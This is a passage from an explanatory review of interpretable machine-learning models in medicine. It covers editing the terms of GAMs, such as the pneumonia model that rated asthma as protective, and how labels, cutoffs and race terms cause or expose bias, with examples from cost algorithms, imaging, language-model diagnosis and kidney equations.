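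Whether a pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana considers the unedited pneumonia model good for a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A hospital that uses the model to decide who gets that care has to repair it first.

### Errors that survive the edit

Caruana advises keeping suspect features in the model during training, so that their effects become visible, and removing them afterwards, rather than deleting them beforehand. If the asthma column were deleted before training, the well-treated asthma patients would still be in the data, and wheezing and chronic lung disease, both among the 46 features, would help to identify them. Weld (2018) explains in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that training extracts as much information as it can from the available features, and so models missing features indirectly.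 Part of the low risk would move to wheezing, and there would be no plot headed "asthma" to alert the reader.

Deleting a term removes a bad signal only if the signal's whole effect is in that term. If asthma and wheezing often occur together, training might give asthma a weight of -0.3 and wheezing a weight of -0.2. Deleting the asthma term would then leave two fifths of the error for an asthmatic patient who wheezes.

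The training algorithm affects how a model divides an effect among correlated features. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of the tree-based GAM described above on records of criminal defendants. One cycled through all features in turn. The other updated whichever feature reduced the error most at each step, which favours a few strong features. Their overall error differed by about 0.5%, but the cycling version showed a clear effect of race on predicted reoffending and the other showed almost none. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect had shifted to stronger features correlated with race. Someone who checked only the second model's plot for race would have seen almost no effect to remove.

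An editor can also leave an error in place if a GA2M's pair terms cancel the correction. For example, the editor could raise the asthma term by 0.5 and, in the grid of age and asthma, lower every cell for asthmatic patients by 0.5. The asthma plot would look repaired, but no prediction would change. Caruana calls this cheating and wants editing tools to check for it.

### Average risk is not untreated risk

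Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as if it had no effect on risk. Wang and colleagues made the same edit and call it conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. If asthma without prompt care added 0.4 to the log odds, the woman in the example would be at -1.1, a risk of 25% rather than 18%. Researchers cannot estimate this effect from the records if nearly all the asthmatic patients in them received prompt care, and withholding care from some patients to measure it would be unethical.

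Weld suggests adding a feature instead of deleting one. If the model were retrained with a feature for whether a patient had recently seen a lung specialist, it could attribute the benefit to the specialist, and asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This works only if the hospital recorded such visits and the data include enough asthmatic patients who had none.

Treatment affects many other curves in the model. The asthma term stood out because treatment had reversed its direction. Where treatment only weakens a danger, the curve rises less steeply than it should but still in the direction a doctor expects, so she has no reason to question it. A doctor reading the model is therefore more likely to notice a treatment effect that looks absurd than one that makes a serious condition look milder.

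Held-out records cannot show whether an edit was right. They also contain well-treated asthmatic patients, so a model that rates asthma as protective predicts their survival better than the repaired model does. An edit that would save lives can therefore slightly lower measured accuracy, so the decision to make it has to rest on medical knowledge.

### Different curves from the same data

Even a doctor who reads every plot carefully sees only how one algorithm fit the data. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets, six of them from health care. The four best had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet their curves often differed.

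In a dataset of 24,508 intensive-care cases, one feature measured how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. These were mostly healthier patients, for whom doctors had not ordered the measurement. The plots from tree-based GAMs showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would lead an attentive reader to the cause. A GAM built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not fit so sharp a drop. The replaced values instead distorted its curve between 300 and 600, so it underestimated the risk of patients in that range, and the artefact was not recognisable in its plot.

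Tree-based models have the opposite weakness, because they can show jumps in risk where the true curve is smooth. For systolic blood pressure, they showed dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues interpret these as thresholds at which doctors start stronger treatment, so that patients just above each one do better. In another experiment, they kept the patients' features but replaced the recorded deaths with outcomes generated from a smooth curve. The tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, though the true curve had neither. This weakens the treatment explanation, because the algorithm can produce steps in the same places without any change in treatment.

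Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, because they did best across tests of accuracy, anomaly detection and agreement with known curves. Before editing a model, it helps to train at least two kinds and compare their curves. A feature that appears in only one may come from the algorithm, although the splines missed the drop at 332, which was real.

### Tools for editing

Caruana and colleagues described editing a model as changing a weight or redrawing a graph. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a browser-based program for this editing. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, delete its effect or make it rise steadily with the smallest possible change. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range and for any chosen subgroup, such as women. It also lists other features in which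 the affected patients differ from the rest. It keeps a history of every edit with the user's reasons and requires the user to confirm each edit before saving.

With a physician on the team, they used it on the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma and corrected a drop in predicted risk above age 100, where the model rated patients about as safe as people 30 years younger. They gave these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. Of the 5,000 patients in the program, 28 were in the selected range, and after the edit the model newly misclassified two survivors among them as deaths. The list of related features showed that the edit mainly affected women, who live longer.

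Another physician used the program on a model, based on 26,564 patients at a large hospital, that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis. The curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and that treatment therefore came too late to be counted in the model. They flattened the dip because a child with a high fever should not trigger fewer alarms than one with a slightly lower fever.

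The edit to blood pressure involved a value judgment as well as medical knowledge. Very few children had extremely low readings, and most of those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician still assigned them a high risk, preferring false alarms to a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there. Two competent editors could therefore produce different models from the same curves.

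In a small user study, seven volunteer data scientists who already used GAMs tried a program for editing these models on one that predicted loan repayment. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with some debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still removed the pattern, one to keep the curve simple and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they liked, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot rule out harmful or malicious edits. Wang and colleagues also expected a large hospital to adapt the sepsis model for use, but they report no results from patients.

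### Doctors read a whole model

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) records what happened when doctors inspected every term of a model. The model estimates whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within three days. Patients did so after 5.7% of 15,589 stays at the University Hospital Münster in Germany.

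The hospital's data contained 169 variables. Most were series of measurements, which the researchers summarised in several ways, such as the lowest oxygen level in the last 12 hours or the trend in blood acidity over three days, producing 1,423 features. Before any doctor saw the model, software selected 80 curves for single features and five terms for pairs of features. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed the 85 plots in four hours. They removed 18 and kept 67, which came from 42 of the original variables.

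The inspection found real faults. Five of the deleted curves concerned a test of how quickly blood clots. The team noticed from the distribution of values that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so curves learned from earlier patients no longer applied. Nobody had raised this problem before. Another deleted curve assigned a higher risk to patients with a medium share of red blood cells than to those with a lower share, which contradicts medical knowledge.

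The final model had an AUC of 0.680 on the most recent patients, up from 0.646 before the inspection. Hegselmann and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model generalises better. But the 80 single curves had already reached 0.681 before the software added the five pairs, all of which the doctors later removed because they could not interpret them. The gain came from dropping the pairs. Removing 13 single curves made practically no difference to the AUC, which is reassuring about the edits' effect on performance but is not evidence that they made the model safer.

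According to the inspection notes, the team marked 33 of the 85 terms as problematic, 17 of them because nobody could work out what they meant, and kept 15 of the 33. The team found it hard to set clear criteria for these decisions, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would often decide differently. The team also tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to understand, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful, even though they were least able to check these curves.

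They marked no term as encoding a disparity in health care. The available features had included sex and patients' route into intensive care, but the software had already dropped both. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that automatic selection may have removed important features like these and made problems impossible to detect.

### Too many terms to read

Inspecting every term is impractical in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The model had 4,456 terms, which would take about 210 hours to read at the Münster team's pace.

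They propose reading such a model one patient at a time, with the terms sorted by how much they add to that patient's risk. For one patient with an estimated risk of 93%, the four largest contributions all came from the number of earlier hospital stays, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. A doctor can read this list quickly, and usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. However, this order makes errors that raise the estimated risk easier to notice than errors that lower it. A term like asthma, which wrongly lowers the risk, would be at the far end of the list, and a patient who wrongly appears safe is least likely to prompt a review.

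Sorting the terms of the whole model by importance has a similar drawback. If importance means how much AUC falls when a term is removed, the term for a rare condition ranks near the bottom, however wrong it is for patients with that condition. Reviewers could therefore miss a faulty term for pregnancy, the example that worried the researchers in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suggest also ranking terms by their largest contribution for any patient, which would move some of these terms up the list.

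This method requires features that mean something to a doctor. Caruana says that GA2Ms do not work as well as deep networks on raw pixels, and a radiologist could not judge a curve for a single pixel. The method can therefore show that a model relies on a column recording the hospital, but it can show reliance on a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray only if someone has already listed the marker as a feature.

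## How do models amplify bias, and does transparency reduce it?

A doctor who reads a model's curves can catch a term that contradicts medical knowledge, such as one that treats asthma as protective. But a model whose weights all make medical sense can still be unfair to a group of patients if the label misses more illness in them than in others, or if a cutoff turns a small difference between groups into a large one.

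### How a cutoff widens a gap

Suppose doctors have labeled many ambiguous cases of chest pain in equally ill men and women, and judged that 45% of the women and 55% of the men had heart disease. If nothing else in the records separates these patients, a model that uses sex will give every woman a risk of 45% and every man 55%. This reproduces the doctors' bias, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the hospital orders further tests for everyone with a risk above 50%, it will test all the men and none of the women. The gap is now 100 points, so the model and its cutoff have together amplified the bias.

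A developer who wants the most accurate yes-or-no answers will choose this cutoff. Flagging a random 45% of the women would agree with the doctors' labels in 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 50.5% of cases, while flagging no women agrees in 55%. Flagging all the men, rather than a random 55% of them, gives the same improvement. Comparing the estimated risks with the labels would not reveal a problem either, since the labels are positive for 45% of the women and 55% of the men.

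A reader of a transparent model could find the term for sex, but it would look small. Risks of 45% and 55% correspond to log odds of -0.20 and +0.20, a difference of only 0.4. She can't tell from the weight how many patients it moves across the cutoff. She has to count the flags for men and women, which she could also do with a black box.

When a model lowers its risk estimates for women, only patients near the cutoff are affected. A woman with an obvious heart attack and an estimated risk of 90% is still tested. Showing doctors the percentage instead of a flag would also help, if they treated 45% and 55% as nearly the same. But the gap between men and women can become permanent once a hospital acts on the flags. If the hospital finds heart disease only in the people it tests, the next model will train on records in which no woman with ambiguous symptoms has the disease.

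### Health costs as a label for illness

In the best-documented case of bias in a clinical model, the bias came from the label, the outcome the model was trained to predict. American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to pick the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could enrol them.

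The algorithm did not use race. Yet among patients at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection with a simulation. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the scores were from actual illness. No real model could be expected to close the whole gap, because the swaps used illnesses recorded in the year after the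 algorithm made its prediction.

The bias arose because the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the scores underestimated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

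The score predicted spending, so it reproduced an existing disparity. The program could then widen that disparity, because patients who had received less care for their illnesses were also less likely to get the extra help. Lower spending this year would also lower a patient's score next year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whether the gap in health grew as a result.

The researchers tested whether a different label would reduce the bias. They trained three models in the same way, each on a different label and without race as an input, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

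| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels would have seemed reasonable to a developer, and each model predicted the other outcomes fairly well. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores.

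The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's features and training method but replaced the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not need the formula to find this fault. They had the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, along with the patients' later health, and they compared illness between Black and White patients with the same score. They call such access rare, because companies usually keep large-scale algorithms and their data secret. A transparent version of the algorithm might not have raised suspicion. Its weights would have given higher scores to people with more diagnoses, more medicines and higher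 past costs, and each weight would have looked sensible to a doctor who believed that the score measured need. The doctor needed to know what the model was predicting, which a company can disclose without disclosing the formula.

A small sample can be enough to choose a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible labels and applies it to the same problem of costs and illness. With 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, the method could identify the label that produced the least bias.

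### Missed diagnoses and missing patients

The number of chronic illnesses is a better label than cost, but it includes only the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed. Suppose that 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show rates of 18% and 12%. A model trained on these records will estimate a lower risk for the second group, and testing it on more records from the same doctors will not reveal the error, because undiagnosed patients are also counted as healthy in those records.

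A readable model sometimes contains clues to this problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which screening for colon cancer, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. None of them is relevant to stroke, but all are more common in the records of people who see doctors often, who are presumably also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. A neurologist who saw sinusitis among the model's weights, which a black box would not show her, would have reason to ask whether the model was predicting strokes or visits to the doctor.

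Missing records cause a similar error when the model is in use. In their narrative review *Bias in medical AI*, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) note that poorer patients undergo fewer tests for some diseases and more often receive care at several institutions, whose record systems may not be connected. They give the example of an emergency department that uses a model based on past diagnoses to decide who gets a bed first. If a patient's heart failure is on record only at another hospital, the model treats her as someone who has never had it and underestimates her risk. Inspecting the model in advance would not reveal this error, because the weight for heart failure is correct. But if the model is transparent, a doctor who knows about the heart failure can add the missing weight herself.

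Models can also do worse for groups with few patients in the training data. Training minimises the average error, and a group that makes up 5% of patients has only 5% of the weight in that average. Many collections of skin images come mainly from light-skinned people in the United States, Europe and Australia, and Cross and colleagues report that melanoma models trained on them do worse on darker skin. They also report that unequal representation of racial groups affected the performance of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, and that its recall, the share of deaths it correctly predicted, fell as low as 25%.

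Developers can make bias worse when they clean the data. They often remove patients with many missing values, but Cross and colleagues warn that this can exclude large parts of some populations. Cross and colleagues prefer to fill in missing values from similar patients, and regard larger and more varied datasets as the most powerful remedy.

Keeping a model short enough to read can also hurt small groups. Suppose a term must lower the average error by at least 0.01 to stay in the model. A term that lowers the error by 0.10 for 5% of patients, and does nothing for the rest, lowers the average by 0.005. The computer will drop it, although it would keep a term that lowers everyone's error by only 0.02. The developer will not see this problem in the overall AUC, but can avoid it by weighting the small group more heavily or by checking the error in each group separately.

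### Race in medical images

A model trained on images has no race column for a developer to delete, but it can learn to recognise race from the images themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks also recognised race in chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists had generally believed that race was nearly impossible to recognise in a scan, and so assumed that most image analysis could not depend on it.

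Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the feature that revealed race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. When they dimmed the brightest parts of the X-ray to hide differences in bone density, the AUC was still about 0.95. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with a single square covering one ninth of the image as with the whole image. They could still identify race after a filter removed so much of the image that the team's radiologists could not tell it was an X-ray.

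Blurring or cropping an image therefore could not stop a model from detecting race. Gichoya and colleagues call this ability an enormous risk and write that models appear to use it to produce different outcomes for different groups. As with the networks that recognised the hospital, their experiments prove that the images encode race but not that a diagnostic model uses it. They trained the networks specifically to find race, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparity in how well models diagnose disease.

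In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on large collections of chest X-rays and counted how often they classified ill patients as healthy. As Gichoya and colleagues summarise the results, this happened more often to Black and female patients than to White and male ones, though the networks were given only the X-rays. Such errors are dangerous because the misclassified patients may wait longer for a radiologist or never see one. Earlier research that Gichoya and colleagues cite also found that small numbers in the training data did not fully explain such disparities, so adding more X-rays from the affected groups may not remove them.

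The labels in these collections come from radiologists' reports. If radiologists missed disease more often in Black women, their reports would wrongly list some of those women as healthy, and a network that repeated the mistake would count as correct. The real gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) connected models' encoding of demographic information with unequal performance in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They compared many image-based disease classifiers and found evidence that the models used demographic shortcuts. Corrections meant to make error rates more equal worked on new patients from the same source as the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest at other hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to remain fairer in new places.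 The corrections probably failed because they fit the link between group and disease in one hospital's patients, and that link differs elsewhere. A hospital that buys a "fair" model therefore has to compare the model's error rates across groups among its own patients.

### What doctors do with a score

In the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected only a small part of the score's bias. They received information about each referred patient and decided whether to consider enrolment. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

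Doctors can also introduce a bias that the model does not have. Cross and colleagues point out that doctors may follow the model's recommendations for some patients and override them for others. Testing the model alone would miss this disparity, because it appears only in what happens to patients afterwards. Separately, researchers have used deliberately biased models to test whether doctors do better when they can see the reasons for a score.

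### Language models and ambiguous cases

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing only the words that describe a patient's race or sex and comparing the answers. The method requires no access to the model's internal numbers. Recent tests of this kind have produced very different results.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each case, describing the patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White and as male or female. The models received either a written description of the scan or the scan itself, with one of three styles of prompt. Each model answered every combination three times, which produced 123,552 answers in total.

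Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex bias. Of their 288 comparisons between groups, 14 were statistically significant at p < 0.05, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. If race and sex had no effect, about 5% of the comparisons, or 14.4, would be expected to cross that threshold. The differences were also modest. For example, GPT-5 diagnosed between 80.5% and 82.3% of the described cases correctly in every version. Horiuchi and colleagues caution that it may be premature to treat the differences as definitive evidence of bias.

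They also suggest that asking a model to think step by step may reduce bias, because none of the 14 differences occurred with that prompt. Ten occurred with the basic prompt and four when the model was asked to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results. With 96 comparisons per prompt, chance alone would produce about five differences for each. The spread from zero to ten is wider than expected from independent tests, but these comparisons reuse the same answers, so false positives tend to cluster. The experiment therefore does not show whether the prompt helps.

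Psychiatric cases gave a much stronger result. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026), McCalla, Li and colleagues wrote 1,152 short patient descriptions. Half described clear cases of anorexia nervosa, and the other half described weight loss and poor appetite that could also fit other diagnoses, such as depression. The descriptions varied the patient's race, sex, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had to name the single most likely diagnosis.

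In the clear cases, the models nearly always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of White patients and 7.4% of Latino patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in White patients, and the gap was widest in one of the larger, more capable models.

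McCalla and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose anorexia in men, but the models diagnosed it in 29.8% of men and 17.5% of women, so they did not simply copy clinicians' bias. The study shows that the description of the patient changed the diagnosis, but the ambiguous cases had no correct answer, so it cannot show which patients the models misdiagnosed.

The size of these gaps partly reflects the form of the question. Each model had to name one diagnosis, so it could not indicate that depression was slightly more likely than anorexia. As with the 50% cutoff for chest pain, a small preference could therefore change the diagnosis almost every time. White women were diagnosed with depression in none of 720 answers, and Latino men with anorexia in only 7 of 720. Because results this extreme came from ten models that otherwise agreed only moderately, it is also important to check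 that nothing else differed between the groups' descriptions. McCalla and colleagues kept the clinical text identical within each matched pair, but the percentages combine all the pairs.

Differences in how ambiguous the cases were may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Each radiology case had one correct answer, and the models had probably seen many of the cases during training, since the journal had published them online. The patient's race is unlikely to have much effect on an answer the model remembers. The studies also used different models and covered different fields of medicine, so neither result can be generalized to all language models.

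*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) compared four language models on psychiatric cases. When the text stated or implied that the patient was African American, the models often proposed worse treatment, even though their diagnoses changed little.

### A race term that anyone could read

One of the most widely used formulas in medicine was biased even though it was transparent. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For about two decades, the standard American equations also raised the estimate if the patient was Black. The 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159.

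A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to 20 or below. If the equation gave a patient who was not Black a rate of 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same blood test, would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and would not yet qualify.

The multiplier reflected a difference in the data behind the equations, where Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the equations applied the same increase to every patient recorded as Black, whatever their build or ancestry. Doctors and laboratories could see the multiplier and kept using it, perhaps because it appeared to have scientific support.

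The term's visibility did make it easier to challenge. A medical student could calculate how it affected a patient's place on the waiting list without access to any hospital's data. "Hidden in plain sight", a 2020 article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, examined race correction in clinical algorithms. In 2021, a task force of American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. If a black box had produced the same disparity through many small contributions from features correlated with race, critics would have had no single number to challenge and would have needed patient data, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

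Other specialties have reconsidered similar corrections. Black patients with lung disease often went undiagnosed, and *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should stop using race to interpret lung function.

Without its race term, the new kidney equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Some Black patients now qualify earlier for specialist care or a transplant, but doctors may also give them too low a dose of a medicine that the kidneys clear. Readers can see from the equation which groups it treats differently, but choosing between these errors requires judging which does more harm.

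### Removing race from a model

Deleting the race column removes bias only if the bias is in that column. This could work for the kidney equation, which had few other features through which race could affect the result. The cost algorithm had no race term to delete, and its bias came from using cost as the label. Adding race would have changed little, since the predicted costs were already about right for both groups.

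Models with many features can also recover much of the information in a deleted column from correlated features. This apparently happened with race in one of the models that Chang and colleagues trained. Gichoya and colleagues' imaging networks detected race in almost every part of the scan.

Hospitals need to record race even if their models do not use it. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients of different races with equal scores only because the hospital had asked patients how they identified. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image datasets include self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can check a model's performance for each racial group.

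### A black box that reduced a disparity

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays receive the same grade. Doctors might attribute the extra pain to something outside the knee, such as stress, but the grading system may instead be missing painful damage. The system is transparent because radiologists follow written criteria for features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, but researchers developed it decades ago in White British populations.

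Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap in pain between Black and other patients, compared with 9% for the standard grades. The X-rays apparently showed damage that the grades had missed. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites the result as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

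Doctors use the grades to help decide who should have a knee replacement, so a better measure of damage could make more Black patients eligible, though Pierson and colleagues did not test this in practice. However, networks can recognise race in X-rays, and a network that did only that could account for part of a racial gap in pain without detecting any damage. The score is therefore useful for treatment only if it also predicts pain among patients of the same race.

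The network's advantage came largely from its training data and its label, which was patients' reported pain. Even a transparent model would have reproduced the radiologists' omissions if it had been trained to match their grades. Pierson and colleagues also found that training on a racially and economically diverse group of patients helped reduce the gap. A transparent model could in principle predict reported pain too, but its developers would first have to know which features of the X-ray to measure.

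## What medical knowledge can be drawn from a model?

Pierson and colleagues' network predicted knee pain from damage that the standard grades had apparently missed. Its score did not describe that damage, so radiologists learned only that the X-rays contained something worth looking for. Whether that counts as medical knowledge depends on what a doctor wants to know.

### Confirming a relation, suggesting one, establishing a cause

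A model can confirm something doctors already believe. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, cancer raised the risk of death, and so did a high level of blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut. To confirm a relation this way, someone has to find it in the model and check that it holds in patients outside the training data.

A model can also suggest a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Researchers then have to describe the pattern the model found clearly enough for others to measure it, and test it on new data, because a search through thousands of patterns turns up some by chance. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2025) presents the scientific method as a search for systematic rules that describe a phenomenon reproducibly and that others can validate. A risk score alone does not provide such a rule, so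 others can check only how well it predicts.

To establish a cause, researchers have to know what would happen to the same patients if someone changed only one thing. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?* (Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh, 2024) gives the example of college basketball in the United States, whose season coincides with the flu season. The number of games in a week therefore predicts flu quite well, except in an unusual year such as the 2009 pandemic, but nobody expects that cancelling games would end a flu season. Researchers usually establish a cause with a randomised trial. Where a trial is impossible, they look for cases in which an arbitrary rule decided who received a treatment, or they adjust for the differences between patients and assume that they have measured all the important ones.

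### The case for readable methods

In *Stop comparing spells*, an essay with no new data, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) argue that unreadable methods teach medicine very little. They compare an opaque method that predicts well to a lucky guess, which "helps once, teaches nothing". They think science should produce knowledge that still applies when the patients, measuring equipment or diseases change, which requires understanding mechanisms. A formula that only fits patterns stops working when conditions change, and because nobody can tell which part failed, researchers have to start again.

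They also criticise journal reviewers who ask only which method has the highest AUC. If the variation from one heartbeat to the next predicted death better than the total variation in heart rate, a table of AUCs would show only that it did. A researcher who knows what the two formulas measure could ask why rapid changes, which physiologists usually attribute to the parasympathetic nerves, matter more in these patients.

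Mangalam and Kiyono accept that a readable formula can be wrong about the body. The QT interval, a stretch of the heart's electrical cycle, shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate before deciding whether it is dangerously long. Bazett's formula divides the measured interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. At 100 beats a minute, when beats are 0.6 seconds apart, a measured interval of 360 milliseconds becomes 465 with Bazett's formula and 427 with Fridericia's. A doctor who uses 450 as the limit would call the first prolonged and the second normal. Any medical student can follow both calculations, but doctors can find out which is closer to the physiology only by measuring hearts.

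Mangalam and Kiyono distinguish three properties in their essay. A method is interpretable if people can read its formula, mechanistically valid if the formula corresponds to a real biological process, and interrogable if people can test its behaviour by changing its inputs, even if they cannot read it. They call these properties independent, but later write that mechanistic validity and interrogability presuppose interpretability. The earlier claim is more convincing, because they also concede that probing a black box can suggest a mechanism to test. Some of their evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They argue that readable reasoning would have made it possible to predict the failure of the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but the fault was in the algorithm's label, not its formula.

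### Sex in a retinal photograph

A model can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, even though doctors don't understand how. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin and colleagues, 2017) reports an AUC of 0.97 for sex, using networks trained on data from 284,335 patients. Ophthalmologists have looked at retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's from women's.

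Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used 173,819 photographs from 84,743 people and software that requires no programming to build a network that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. At a London eye hospital with a different camera, the network was right for 78.6% of photographs, so a quirk of one camera is unlikely to explain the whole result. The retinas of men and women must differ in some visible way that ophthalmologists had not known about, but the difference cannot be identified from the AUC.

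Korot and colleagues looked for the difference. At the London hospital, the network was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and 69.4% of those with a diseased one, which suggests that it uses the fovea. However, eyes with a diseased fovea may be abnormal elsewhere too, and saliency maps also highlighted the optic nerve and the large blood vessels. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the optic disc was important for another network, built by Munk and colleagues. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind these predictions as elusive, even with heat maps.

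A readable model gives a more specific answer. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita and colleagues used logistic regression on features that doctors already knew how to measure, such as the angles of blood vessels. They found that women's retinas reflected more green and blue light and that their optic discs were more oval. The AUC was only 0.78. Korot and colleagues attribute the gap between this and their own model's AUC to the limits of features chosen by people, but the comparison is unfair because their model was trained on more than 170,000 photographs and Yamashita's on 111. More fundamentally, the regression could include only features that someone had already thought to measure.

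### Jumps in pneumonia risk at 67 and 86

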